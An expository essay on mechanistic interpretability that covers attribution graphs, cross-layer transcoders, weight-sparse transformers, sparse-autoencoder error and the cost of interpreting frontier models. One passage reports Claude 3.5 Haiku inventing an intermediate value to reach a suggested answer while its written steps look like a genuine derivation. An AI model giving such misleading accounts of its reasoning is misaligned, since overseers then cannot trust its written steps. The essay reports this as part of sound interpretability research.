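Nobody can search a large language model for a formula they already know, because most of what it does has no known formula. Attribution graphs are a more general approach. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced this version of the method at Anthropic, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. To build a graph, researchers do the following:

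1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs using a few active features at a time, and each feature can affect every later layer. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They put these features in place of the MLPs, which gives a replacement model. For a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts.
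3. They fit the replacement to one prompt. They copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed, and add "error nodes" that correct whatever the features get wrong. The output now matches exactly.
4. They draw the graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the likely outputs, and its edges are the effects of one node on another.
5. They prune it. Removing about 90% of the nodes typically costs only about 20% of the behaviour explained.
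6. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
7. They change the corresponding features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the effects in step 4 simply add up:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad \text{input}_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target. Suppose the alloy network has a feature for weak grain boundaries. In a fast-cooled casting, "boron" contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 to it and "fast cooling" contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The total of 2.2 exceeds a threshold of 1.5, so the feature becomes active.

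*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives a simple example, in which Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also has a weaker shortcut that runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step reasoning is real but only part of the explanation.

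#### How often it works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small part of what the model did. The interventions are also a fairly loose check, because researchers usually changed several features at once and tried different ranges of layers before choosing the one with the largest effect. In a broader test, a graph's predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good for nearby layers but much worse for distant ones.

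The transcoder can also omit steps in the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs in which each feature can affect all later layers with graphs in which it affects only its own. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long in the first kind and 3.7 in the second. Shorter paths are easier to read, but on one prompt they left out a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. The post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy model with a known multi-step circuit, which the transcoder represented as a sum of one-step effects. The usual pressure towards sparse features encouraged this.

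A graph that predicts a network's output correctly can still omit steps in the network's reasoning, which is a serious problem for microscope AI. Suppose a network predicts cracking in alloys by first estimating how much liquid remains late in freezing. A graph that connects composition directly to cracking could make the same predictions but leave out the amount of remaining liquid, which is the part metallurgists would most like to learn.

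#### What frozen attention leaves out

An attention head compares the current position with earlier ones and copies information from those that match. An attribution graph that holds the attention patterns fixed shows what the head copied, but not why it attended to that position. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes the answer to the earlier word "Sally". This explains very little without the reason the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which leaving out this reason made the graphs essentially useless.

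Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap. The score that a head gives to an earlier position depends on the product of the residual streams at the two positions, so researchers can split it into contributions from pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms for errors and offsets}$$

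The features at the current position have directions $v_i$ and strengths $a_i$, those at the earlier position have directions $v_j$ and strengths $b_j$, and $W_{QK}$ holds the head's learned weights. In the example above, the heads looked for names, particularly those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers prevented those heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names.

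When Haiku judged whether a banana is yellow, one group of attention heads responded when the object and the colour went together, and another group responded when they clashed. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads helped the model check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the word "yellow", and anyone who assumed that the model reasons as people do would have described the wrong mechanism.

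The new method still leaves some of the model's reasoning unexplained. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it showed that the model finds the right letter through certain heads that look for a "correct answer" feature. But error nodes obscured how the model linked 1945 to the end of the war, the step that relies on knowledge of the world. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head did not attend to the other positions.

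### From one trace to a general rule

An attribution graph describes what happened on one input. In a slow-cooled casting with the same amount of boron, the feature for weak grain boundaries would receive only 1.0, which is below its threshold of 1.5, so it would be inactive and would not appear in the graph. The graph for the fast-cooled casting would link boron to weak boundaries, but neither graph would contain the rule that boron has this effect only when cooling is fast. To find that rule, the inspectors would have to compare many castings or read the weights and the threshold directly.

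Comparing many inputs requires units that stay the same across them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Larger dictionaries made the features even narrower. This feature splitting, a problem with sparse autoencoders, can make one general rule look like many unrelated special cases.

Reading the weights requires a measure of connection strength that does not depend on the input. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, an earlier study, separated the effect of one feature on another into a part that depends on the input and a part that doesn't. For a cross-layer transcoder, the fixed part is the virtual weight V, which measures how well what one feature writes matches what another reads. Unfortunately, millions of features share the same residual stream, so many pairs have large virtual weights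 by accident even though they never occur together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore weighted each connection by how often and how strongly its features are active at the same time:

$$V^{\text{weighted}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

A large weight between "boron" and "Swiss spelling" would drop to zero if the two never occurred together. Many more of the remaining connections made sense.

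The correction can remove connections that matter, because one feature may have its effect by keeping another inactive. Manganese, for example, can protect steel from cracking by tying up sulphur. If a network's "manganese" feature always suppressed its "harmful sulphur" feature, the two would never be active together, and the formula would delete the connection between them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on co-occurrence will miss such effects. Graphs for single prompts have a similar gap, since by default they include only active features.

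#### A general circuit for addition

The researchers recovered a fairly general circuit for the sums Haiku does without writing out its working. On 36 + 59, one path computed the last digit, 5, while others estimated the size of the answer, and together they gave 95. The team then took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, kept the features active on at least ten of them, and examined the virtual weights between those features. Most connections were interpretable. Some features detected the inputs. Others acted like entries in a lookup table, such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", and fed features for the sum.

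The researchers made many mistakes in labelling features before they plotted each one over every sum. For instance, they thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was a feature for any sum ending in 5. The alloy laboratory could make similar plots by varying boron and cooling speed over a grid, as long as it trusted the network's predictions for castings that nobody had made. The addition circuit was also a set of overlapping rules of thumb, not a procedure with one confident result. A large model's knowledge of a subject may have the same form, in which case an accurate account of its reasoning would be long and untidy.

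### Networks with fewer connections

Another option is to train a network whose connections are simple from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places.

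"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" studied language models trained with most of their weights set to zero. It found the circuit for a task by deleting as many parts of the model as possible while keeping performance at a set level. Each deleted part was fixed at its average value instead of zero. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and deleting only the circuit destroyed it.

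One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit for this task had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detected the quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and an attention head later copied that record to the end of the string.

The circuit for closing nested lists provides stronger evidence because it let the researchers predict new mistakes. According to the circuit, the model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket when it needed two. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The alloy laboratory would want this sort of confirmation for an extracted rule, since a prediction about an untested case is much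 harder to get right by accident than a description of known ones.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights. It reports explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones. Weights in dense models are hard to explain because the same weight can do something different in each of many circuits.

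The main obstacle is the amount of computation and labor required. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect to interpret leading models fully this way. Each of the three circuits they explained by hand took a researcher about a day, and they chose those three because they looked simple. Bushnaq and colleagues applied parameter decomposition to a small language model. This method avoids retraining because it splits up the weights the model already has, but it is also hard to scale.

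A narrow scientific model like the alloy network might be small enough to retrain with 100 times the compute. But the sparse version would also have to keep whatever lets the original beat existing theories, and the Python experiments do not show whether it would. Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's feature for single or double quotes and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. A test on another feature had a weaker effect.

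### Reasoning spread over many tokens

All of these methods explain one output token at a time. A language model that works through a problem in writing may produce thousands of tokens, each depending on the earlier ones. A pruned attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes. At 200 nodes per token, the graphs for a 2,000-token solution would have 400,000 nodes in total, and the connections between the graphs would still be missing.

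Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku planned a rhyme while completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and the line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Changing the features affected the output only when the researchers did so at the line break. The features also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, so the model was writing towards its planned ending. The researchers found features of this kind in about half of the poems they studied, either because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder sometimes fails to capture the plan.

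The success depended on knowing where to look for a plan, which in a rhyming couplet is obviously the end of a line. But a decisive step in a long scientific argument might be anywhere, and no existing method on this list would identify it without a graph for each candidate token.

Reading a model's written reasoning is easier than examining its internals, but the written steps can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Haiku, given a suggested answer, worked backwards to invent an intermediate value that would lead to it. The written steps nonetheless looked like a derivation. Experiments with the J-lens showed that models also do some of their reasoning without writing it down. An inspector would therefore need to check at least the important written steps against the internals, for example by changing the features for an intermediate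 result and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

### Lifting an algorithm out of a scientific model

Another kind of extraction takes a working part out of the model and uses it on its own. One researcher did this with scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in millions of single cells. The researcher used AI agents to propose and review hypotheses, and searched the model's 96 attention heads for structures that matched known biology. Some heads contained a curved surface with about eight to ten dimensions that tracked the development of blood cells, with stem cells at one end and mature cell types along separate branches.

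The researcher then copied the weights of those heads unchanged, added a small trained adapter and an output stage, and compared the resulting model with tools biologists use. It ordered cells by maturity better than every alternative tested. Its results on classifying cells were mixed, and simpler methods did better on some measures. A conventional classifier with 175,000 trainable parameters attached to scGPT did significantly worse than the model on six of eight measures, which suggests that not just any flexible classifier would have done as well.

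The extracted part was 17.5 megabytes. Using only one head reduced it to 5.9 megabytes, and a mathematical compression reduced that to 0.73 megabytes, with some loss of accuracy. When the researcher removed the compressed version's 64 components one at a time, four of them accounted for 66% of the drop in performance. These four corresponded to recognisable programmes of gene activity in blood formation.

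This is one of the better demonstrations that a model's internals can yield something useful, and the surface held up on cells from a separate group of donors. But the search looked for structures that matched a developmental order biologists already knew, so it produced a better tool for a familiar task, not a new account of how blood cells develop. At four bytes per number, even the smallest version contains about 180,000 numbers, far more than a person can follow. The four main components are closer to what microscope AI needs, but knowing which gene programmes matter doesn't explain how they act on one another.

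Some scientific models may not contain that kind of relation. The study of Geneformer, another model of gene activity, found organised biological knowledge but, in the words of its title, "minimal regulatory logic", meaning little about how genes switch one another on and off. If that is right, better methods for tracing circuits would not recover those rules from Geneformer, and researchers would have to train a different model to find them.

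## The part of the computation that decompositions leave unexplained

If inspectors find no rule about boron in the alloy network, either the network never learned one or their method missed it. To tell which, they need to know how large the unexplained remainder is and what it contains.

### How researchers measure the remainder

The most common measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. If h is an activation, ĥ its reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, then

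$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and guessing the average every time scores 1. Researchers also measure how the error affects the model by replacing h with ĥ, running the remaining layers as usual, and recording how much the loss rises.

Attribution graphs need a different measure because they represent the unexplained part as error nodes. Each error node is specific to one input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, and has no label a person could read. A graph's completeness score is the share of the influence on its nodes that comes from features and input tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that runs from the input to the output entirely through features. If every node in a three-step graph gets 80% of its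 influence from features or tokens, completeness is 80%, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

Researchers often call the unexplained part "dark matter". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the name covers several different quantities, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

### Why a small figure can mislead

A low FVU can mean only that the SAE has reproduced something large and uninteresting. In the middle layers of the ten language models that Delisle and Tan (2026) studied in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, between 70 and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. The cause is a few huge values that help the model direct its attention and often depend little on the text. If $w_1$ is the share of variance along that direction, the total splits into

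$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{direction}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

The SAE reproduces the dominant direction almost perfectly, so that direction adds almost nothing to the unexplained variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, all other directions together made up only about 0.11% of the variance. The SAE failed to explain 33% of that, or about 0.04% of the total, so by the usual score it explained 99.96% of the variance.

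The same direction distorts rankings of which features matter. An SAE can rebuild it from many combinations of entries, and deleting any one of them upsets the balance between the others and damages the model. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose deletion did the most harm failed to reappear when Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE from another random start. An inspector who ranked the alloy network's features by their effect might spend months on features that a retrained SAE would not contain. Removing the direction before training and restoring it afterwards avoids this problem. It also cut the error on the rest by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, though by less than 5% in the other models.

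Measures based on loss can also understate how much an SAE misses. Researchers often report "loss recovered", which compares the increase in loss from replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction to the increase from deleting the activations altogether. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.3 with the SAE in place and to 12 when the activations are deleted. The SAE has recovered 9.7 of a possible 10, or 97%. But if each doubling of training compute lowers the loss by 0.1, a rise of 0.3 is equivalent to losing three doublings, so the model with the SAE predicts only as well as one trained with an eighth of the compute.

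This translation into training compute became influential in 2024, when OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced one layer's activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. Tracing a circuit through many layers would require many such replacements, and their errors could add up.

Newer training methods have reduced the damage. A short extra round of training that targets the model's predictions, rather than its activations, closes 20 to 50% of the gap in loss. Delisle and Tan's correction reduced the damage by up to 44%. But even a small rise in loss can accompany a large drop in ability, because loss is averaged over all text, and a strong model that had lost most of its specialised knowledge could still predict the many words that don't require it.

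### What the remainder contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this remainder in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from 300 long texts. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map on 150,000 activations to predict the error, h − ĥ, from h, and tested it on the rest.

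The maps predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its size, which they could not have done if the errors were random. The results varied between SAEs, from 15 to 72% for the vector and from 70 to 95% for the size. Larger SAEs also made large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

The half that a linear map can predict probably consists partly of features the SAE has not learned. If an SAE has no entry for bismuth, its error will contain the bismuth direction whenever bismuth is present, and a linear map can recover that direction from the activation. This half may also contain dense signals, which are spread over too many directions for a few entries to describe. Engels and colleagues think the other half, the nonlinear error, comes mostly from the SAE itself, for example from entries that point slightly the wrong way or have the wrong strength.

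They then compared SAEs of different sizes. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 60 active entries per token, the unexplained fraction followed the curve

$$\mathrm{FVU}(W) = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

where W is the number of entries. The nonlinear part stayed at about 0.122 whatever the size. The curve implies the following breakdown, as a percentage of variance:

| Dictionary entries | Features not yet learned | Other linear error | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
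|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 31.1 |
| About 1 million | 3.3 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 21.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.4 | 12.2 | 18.6 |

The last row is an extrapolation. In some other layers the nonlinear error fell slightly as dictionaries grew, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* treats the origin of the constant term as unresolved. The problem of a single dominant direction has little effect on these figures. Delisle and Tan found that excluding that direction barely changed the FVU of the Gemma 2 and Llama SAEs that Engels and colleagues used.

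The evidence about what each part contains is weaker than the evidence about its size. Engels and colleagues tested their account on artificial activations with known features. When they added noise to the activations or to the reconstructions, their estimates tracked each kind of noise, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed when they built the activations from random directions instead of an SAE's entries. They also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the real error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the direction the account predicts, but they are small, so the nonlinear part may also contain some real features.

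### Why new knowledge tends to end up there

An SAE learns whatever most reduces its error. Suppose the alloy laboratory uses a general language model that has learned a new concept about cracking. The concept is active on one token in a million, and when active it accounts for 1% of the activation's variance. Its share of the total variance is

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-8}$$

or one part in a hundred million. Leaving it out would change an FVU of 0.2 by 0.00000001. A concept of the same strength that is active on one token in a thousand is worth a thousand times as much to the SAE.

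The curve for Gemma 2 9B shows roughly when the concept would earn a place. Its slope gives the amount of variance that one more entry explains:

- With 16,384 entries, another entry explains about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ of the variance, which is 240 times what the new concept offers.
- With a million entries, another entry explains about 10⁻⁸, so the concept is just worth including.
- For a concept active on one token in a billion, the dictionary would need about 200 million entries.

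These sizes are probably optimistic, because they assume that the SAE uses each new entry for the most valuable missing concept. In practice, it also splits common concepts into narrower ones. The concept also has to appear often enough in the training data for the SAE to learn it. It would appear about 100 times in the 100 million tokens that Engels and colleagues used to train an SAE, and about five times in the 5 million that Delisle and Tan used.

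*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) addresses this last problem. In ordinary training, a feature's learning speed depends on how often it occurs, and the paper's method divides out that factor. On artificial data with 16,384 known features, the method recovered features better than ordinary training did, with fewer updates. But the dictionary in that test had one entry for each feature, and nobody knows how many entries a real model would need.

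Knowledge that people lack often concerns unusual cases, since common ones have been studied more. A concept active in most nickel alloys is more likely to be in a textbook than one that matters only when an alloy contains traces of bismuth and has cooled in a particular way. But new concepts can also be common, and AlphaZero's new chess ideas, for example, may come up often in its games.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It changed one fact in a language model by editing the weights, then drew attribution graphs with a transcoder trained on the unedited model. The median replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts that required the new fact, but barely changed on related prompts that did not require it. The completeness score fell by only about 0.06, so someone who relied on it might have missed the problem. The graph still reproduced the model's answer because the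 error nodes absorbed what the features could not represent. Training the transcoder further on the edited model, using general text from a wiki, did not help. The calculation would predict this, since very little general text involves any one fact. The experiment covered 20 edits, and a network may not store an edited fact the way it stores one learned in ordinary training.

The laboratory could make its concept less rare by training an SAE only on texts and records about casting. A concept active on one token in a million might then become active on one in a thousand, and its share of the variance would rise from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller error on Gemma 2 9B than general-purpose SAEs did, and less of that error was linear, which suggests that the clinical SAEs had learned more of the available features. This approach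 requires knowing which subject to look in, so it suits the modest version of microscope AI better than the strong one.

### What the remainder does in the model

A large remainder would matter less if the model ignored it, but SAE errors are as harmful as real changes in what the model represents. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that putting SAE reconstructions into a model raised its loss more than random changes of the same size. Later work found that the difference disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another, so SAE errors do not seem to be unusually harmful.

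Engels and colleagues also restored each part of the error separately in Gemma 2 9B, and each recovered roughly as much of the lost performance as its size would suggest. If the nonlinear part were noise that the model did not use, restoring it should have made no difference. This does not prove that the nonlinear part contains readable knowledge, because restoring it also moves the activation closer to what the later layers normally receive.

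Experiments on circuits show the same ambiguity. In one exploratory project, Gemma 2 2B had to choose a verb that agreed with a subject earlier in the sentence, as in "The girls that the assistants hate go". When the experimenters replaced the error nodes at the last word with their averages in nearly every layer, performance fell to 13% of normal. Restoring 25 features in layers 18 and 19, with the error nodes still averaged, brought it back to between 75 and 85%. The error nodes in earlier layers had apparently helped the model compute features that the SAEs could describe only in later layers. One explanation is that the model builds a feature over several layers, and an SAE trained on a single layer leaves the unfinished versions in its error. Another is that averaging the error nodes simply disrupted the layers that followed. Either way, a graph of only the readable features would have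 left out most of what produced the answer.

#### Units that are active too often

A concept can also be hard to find because it is always present. SAEs are designed on the assumption that only a few concepts are present at once, so an entry that is active on a tenth of all tokens or more, called a dense latent, looks like a failure. Dense latents are hard to interpret because the texts that activate them have little in common, and some SAE designers penalise them.

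In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from the training method or from the model. They took an SAE trained on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B and removed the directions covered by its dense latents from the activations. A new SAE trained on what was left had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still had dense latents. The model therefore carries signals that are active most of the time.

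Some of these signals track recognisable properties, such as the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, whether a word carries meaning or only grammar, and the first letter of the next token. One pair of latents closely followed the model's uncertainty about its next word, and removing that signal changed the uncertainty. Others seemed to track the current topic, so the same latent stood for different ideas in different texts, and an inspector looking for one fixed meaning would not find it.

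Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are mixtures of ordinary features. The form of the latents also depends on the method. Many come in pairs that point in opposite directions, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that such pairs are optimal when an SAE must represent a dense quantity without negative strengths. The pairs disappear when the SAE allows negative strengths, so a pair may reflect one real quantity rather than two separate concepts.

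The most useful thing the alloy network has learned could be a dense signal. The amount of liquid left late in freezing, for example, has some value in every casting. An SAE designed to avoid dense latents might spread this quantity over many entries or leave it in the remainder, and an inspector looking for crisp, occasional concepts would probably overlook it.

### Whether better methods will remove the problem

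Some of the remainder is probably noise, and some is variation that the model does not use. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that transcoders reconstruct activations much better than a short list of the strongest neurons does. But after a small trained correction was added to the neurons' output, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did. Much of the variance that transcoders explain therefore seems to have little effect on the model's output. A large FVU can overstate how much an explanation misses, just as a small one can understate it.

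Larger, specialised and corrected SAEs also leave less unexplained, but they have not removed the remainder. When Engels and colleagues replaced the SAE's own choice of entries with a more powerful search, the total error fell by 3 to 5% and its nonlinear part hardly changed. The outputs of earlier SAEs explained at most about 10% of the total error. Even after Delisle and Tan's correction, the SAEs failed to explain a substantial part of the variance outside the dominant direction.

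#### Neurons and their weak activations

Decomposing an MLP into all its neurons requires no error node, because the MLP's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons write. Arora and colleagues give this as a main reason to prefer neurons. In their test of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference for the right verb almost perfectly when every other neuron was held at its average. Holding those 200 at their averages instead removed nearly all of the preference.

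A list of 200 neurons leaves out everything the other neurons do. The test measured only the difference in score between two forms of a verb, so the averaged neurons could have affected anything else the model predicts. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the method kept 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The guarantee also covers only MLPs, so attention layers and the residual stream still need some other description.

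Most of the evidence that neurons are interpretable concerns strong activations. When Goodfire deleted most of the weaker ones, the loss rose by 2.9%. If the model's loss were 2.0 and each doubling of training compute lowered it by 0.1, that rise would be equivalent to losing about a third of the training compute. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that neurons are about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but much harder when the examples include weaker ones. They studied only strong activations in detail, but say informal checks suggest that weak ones may be just as interpretable.

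Weak activations could add up to something important. Suppose that 400 neurons each add a vector of size 0.05 to the residual stream. Their combined contribution has a size of only about 1 if they write in unrelated directions, but 20 if they all write in the same direction, which is twice the contribution of a strong neuron that adds 10. In that case, deleting all the weak activations would remove a concept that doesn't appear in any list of strong neurons.

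Rare phrases provide some evidence that strong neurons miss this kind of concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a unit that detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature's strongest activation was on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron's almost never was. The figure for neurons in a newer mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, was 20.1%. The model may never have represented some of these phrases as single concepts, so their features could be artifacts of the transcoder. If it did represent them, it used combinations of neurons, which a list of individual neurons would not show.

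A similar doubt applies to the transcoder's other features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders from a new random start, most of the features that reappeared matched individual neurons. The features that didn't match neurons were less stable and matched the MLP's computation poorly. An inspector who found a new alloy concept among them would have reason to suspect that it was an artifact of the method, but one who studied only strong neurons might never see it.

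The alloy laboratory can check how much its explanation misses by measuring the network's advantage over existing theories. Suppose the best theory classifies 80% of test castings correctly and the network classifies 90%. When the inspectors hold every weak activation at its average, the network's accuracy falls to 84%. Its lead over the theory has shrunk from ten points to four, so most of what the laboratory hoped to learn depended on activations that the explanation leaves out.

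## Reading a whole frontier model

The alloy laboratory can take its network apart several times and see what breaks. The strong version of microscope AI requires the same work on models with a trillion parameters or more, which have more units to describe and far more connections between them. Researchers also have less time, because a newer model soon replaces the one they are studying. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, came out on 7 April. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, and the card for Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later.

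### The largest published decompositions

In 2024 it was still unclear whether sparse autoencoders would work on a commercial model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. In the largest dictionary, 65% of entries did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35% at 4 million entries and 2% at 1 million. The largest dictionary was about eight times the size of the second largest but had only about four times as many working entries, roughly 12 million instead of 2.7 million.

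Since that project and OpenAI's work on GPT-4 in the same year, some researchers have covered every layer of smaller models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for example, provides dictionaries for all layers of seven Qwen models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters.

| Date | Model | Part covered | Dictionary entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | One layer | 34 million |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | One layer | 16 million |
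| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The MLPs of every layer | 30 million |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.5-27B | Every layer | About 5 million, or 80,000 per layer |

Others have moved to larger models, one layer at a time. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* described a dictionary for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire modified the software that serves the model so that it also copied out activations. Ten machines with eight GPUs each collected activations for 3 billion tokens in about six hours. A simpler approach would have taken close to a week on the same hardware. The compressed activations from one layer filled about 33 terabytes, so the same sample from every layer of a 60-layer model would fill about 2,000 terabytes.

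Nobody knows how large a complete dictionary would have to be. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. The 30 million seems to include the idle entries, and the 12 million working ones would be about 1% of a billion.

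### What a full reading would cost

Suppose the inspectors want a dictionary with 100 million entries, and the model's activations at each layer have 10,000 numbers. The encoder needs one weight for every combination of entry and number, and so does the decoder:

$$2 \times 10^{8} \times 10^{4} = 2 \times 10^{12}$$

The dictionary for one layer would have 2 trillion parameters, twice as many as all of Kimi K2. Encoding a single token would take a trillion multiplications, about as many as running a dense model with a trillion parameters on that token. Sixty layers would need 120 trillion parameters. Templeton and colleagues also found that training compute grows with the number of entries multiplied by the number of training steps, and that when more compute is available, it is best to increase both. A dictionary three times as large therefore takes more than three times as much compute to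 train well.

Neurons can be described without first building a dictionary. If a model has 10 million neurons and each description costs 10 cents, the total is 1 million dollars, which is affordable for a company that trains such models. Describing the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately would raise the cost to 2 million dollars. Some descriptions may still apply after the model is fine-tuned, because Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the long first stage of training. A newly pretrained model would need new descriptions. People could not practically read them all, since reading 10 million descriptions at one a second for eight hours a day would take almost a year.

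Describing the model's reasoning would cost much more, because the reasoning lies in how neurons combine. Ten million neurons form about 50 trillion pairs, which would cost 5 trillion dollars to describe at 10 cents a pair. But most pairs are unrelated. If each neuron strongly affects only 100 later ones, there are 1 billion connections, which would cost 100 million dollars to describe. There would also be 100 billion chains of three neurons, which would cost 10 billion dollars, and each neuron added to the chain would multiply the cost by 100.

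Larger models make this worse, even if every neuron stays readable. By inneratom-ai's count, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so the number of possible pairs among those neurons rises about 400-fold, from 98 million to 41 billion.

### How an agent describes a unit

Nobody could write millions of descriptions by hand, so researchers give the job to language models. Early systems showed a model some text that activated a neuron and asked for a summary. Newer ones use agents that can run experiments. The research agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which is built on Claude Opus 4.1, explains the parts of a circuit one at a time. A typical procedure, applied to a unit in the alloy network, would go like this:

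1. The agent collects castings that activate the unit strongly, weakly and not at all.
2. It proposes several explanations, such as "high sulphur" and "high sulphur with little manganese". The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* writes three to five in each round.
3. It chooses experiments that would tell them apart. Here it could invent pairs of castings that differ only in manganese. In a language model it can also change the unit, look at which words the unit promotes, or examine attention patterns.
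4. It studies the results, revises its explanations and repeats the cycle until it has no more experiments to run.
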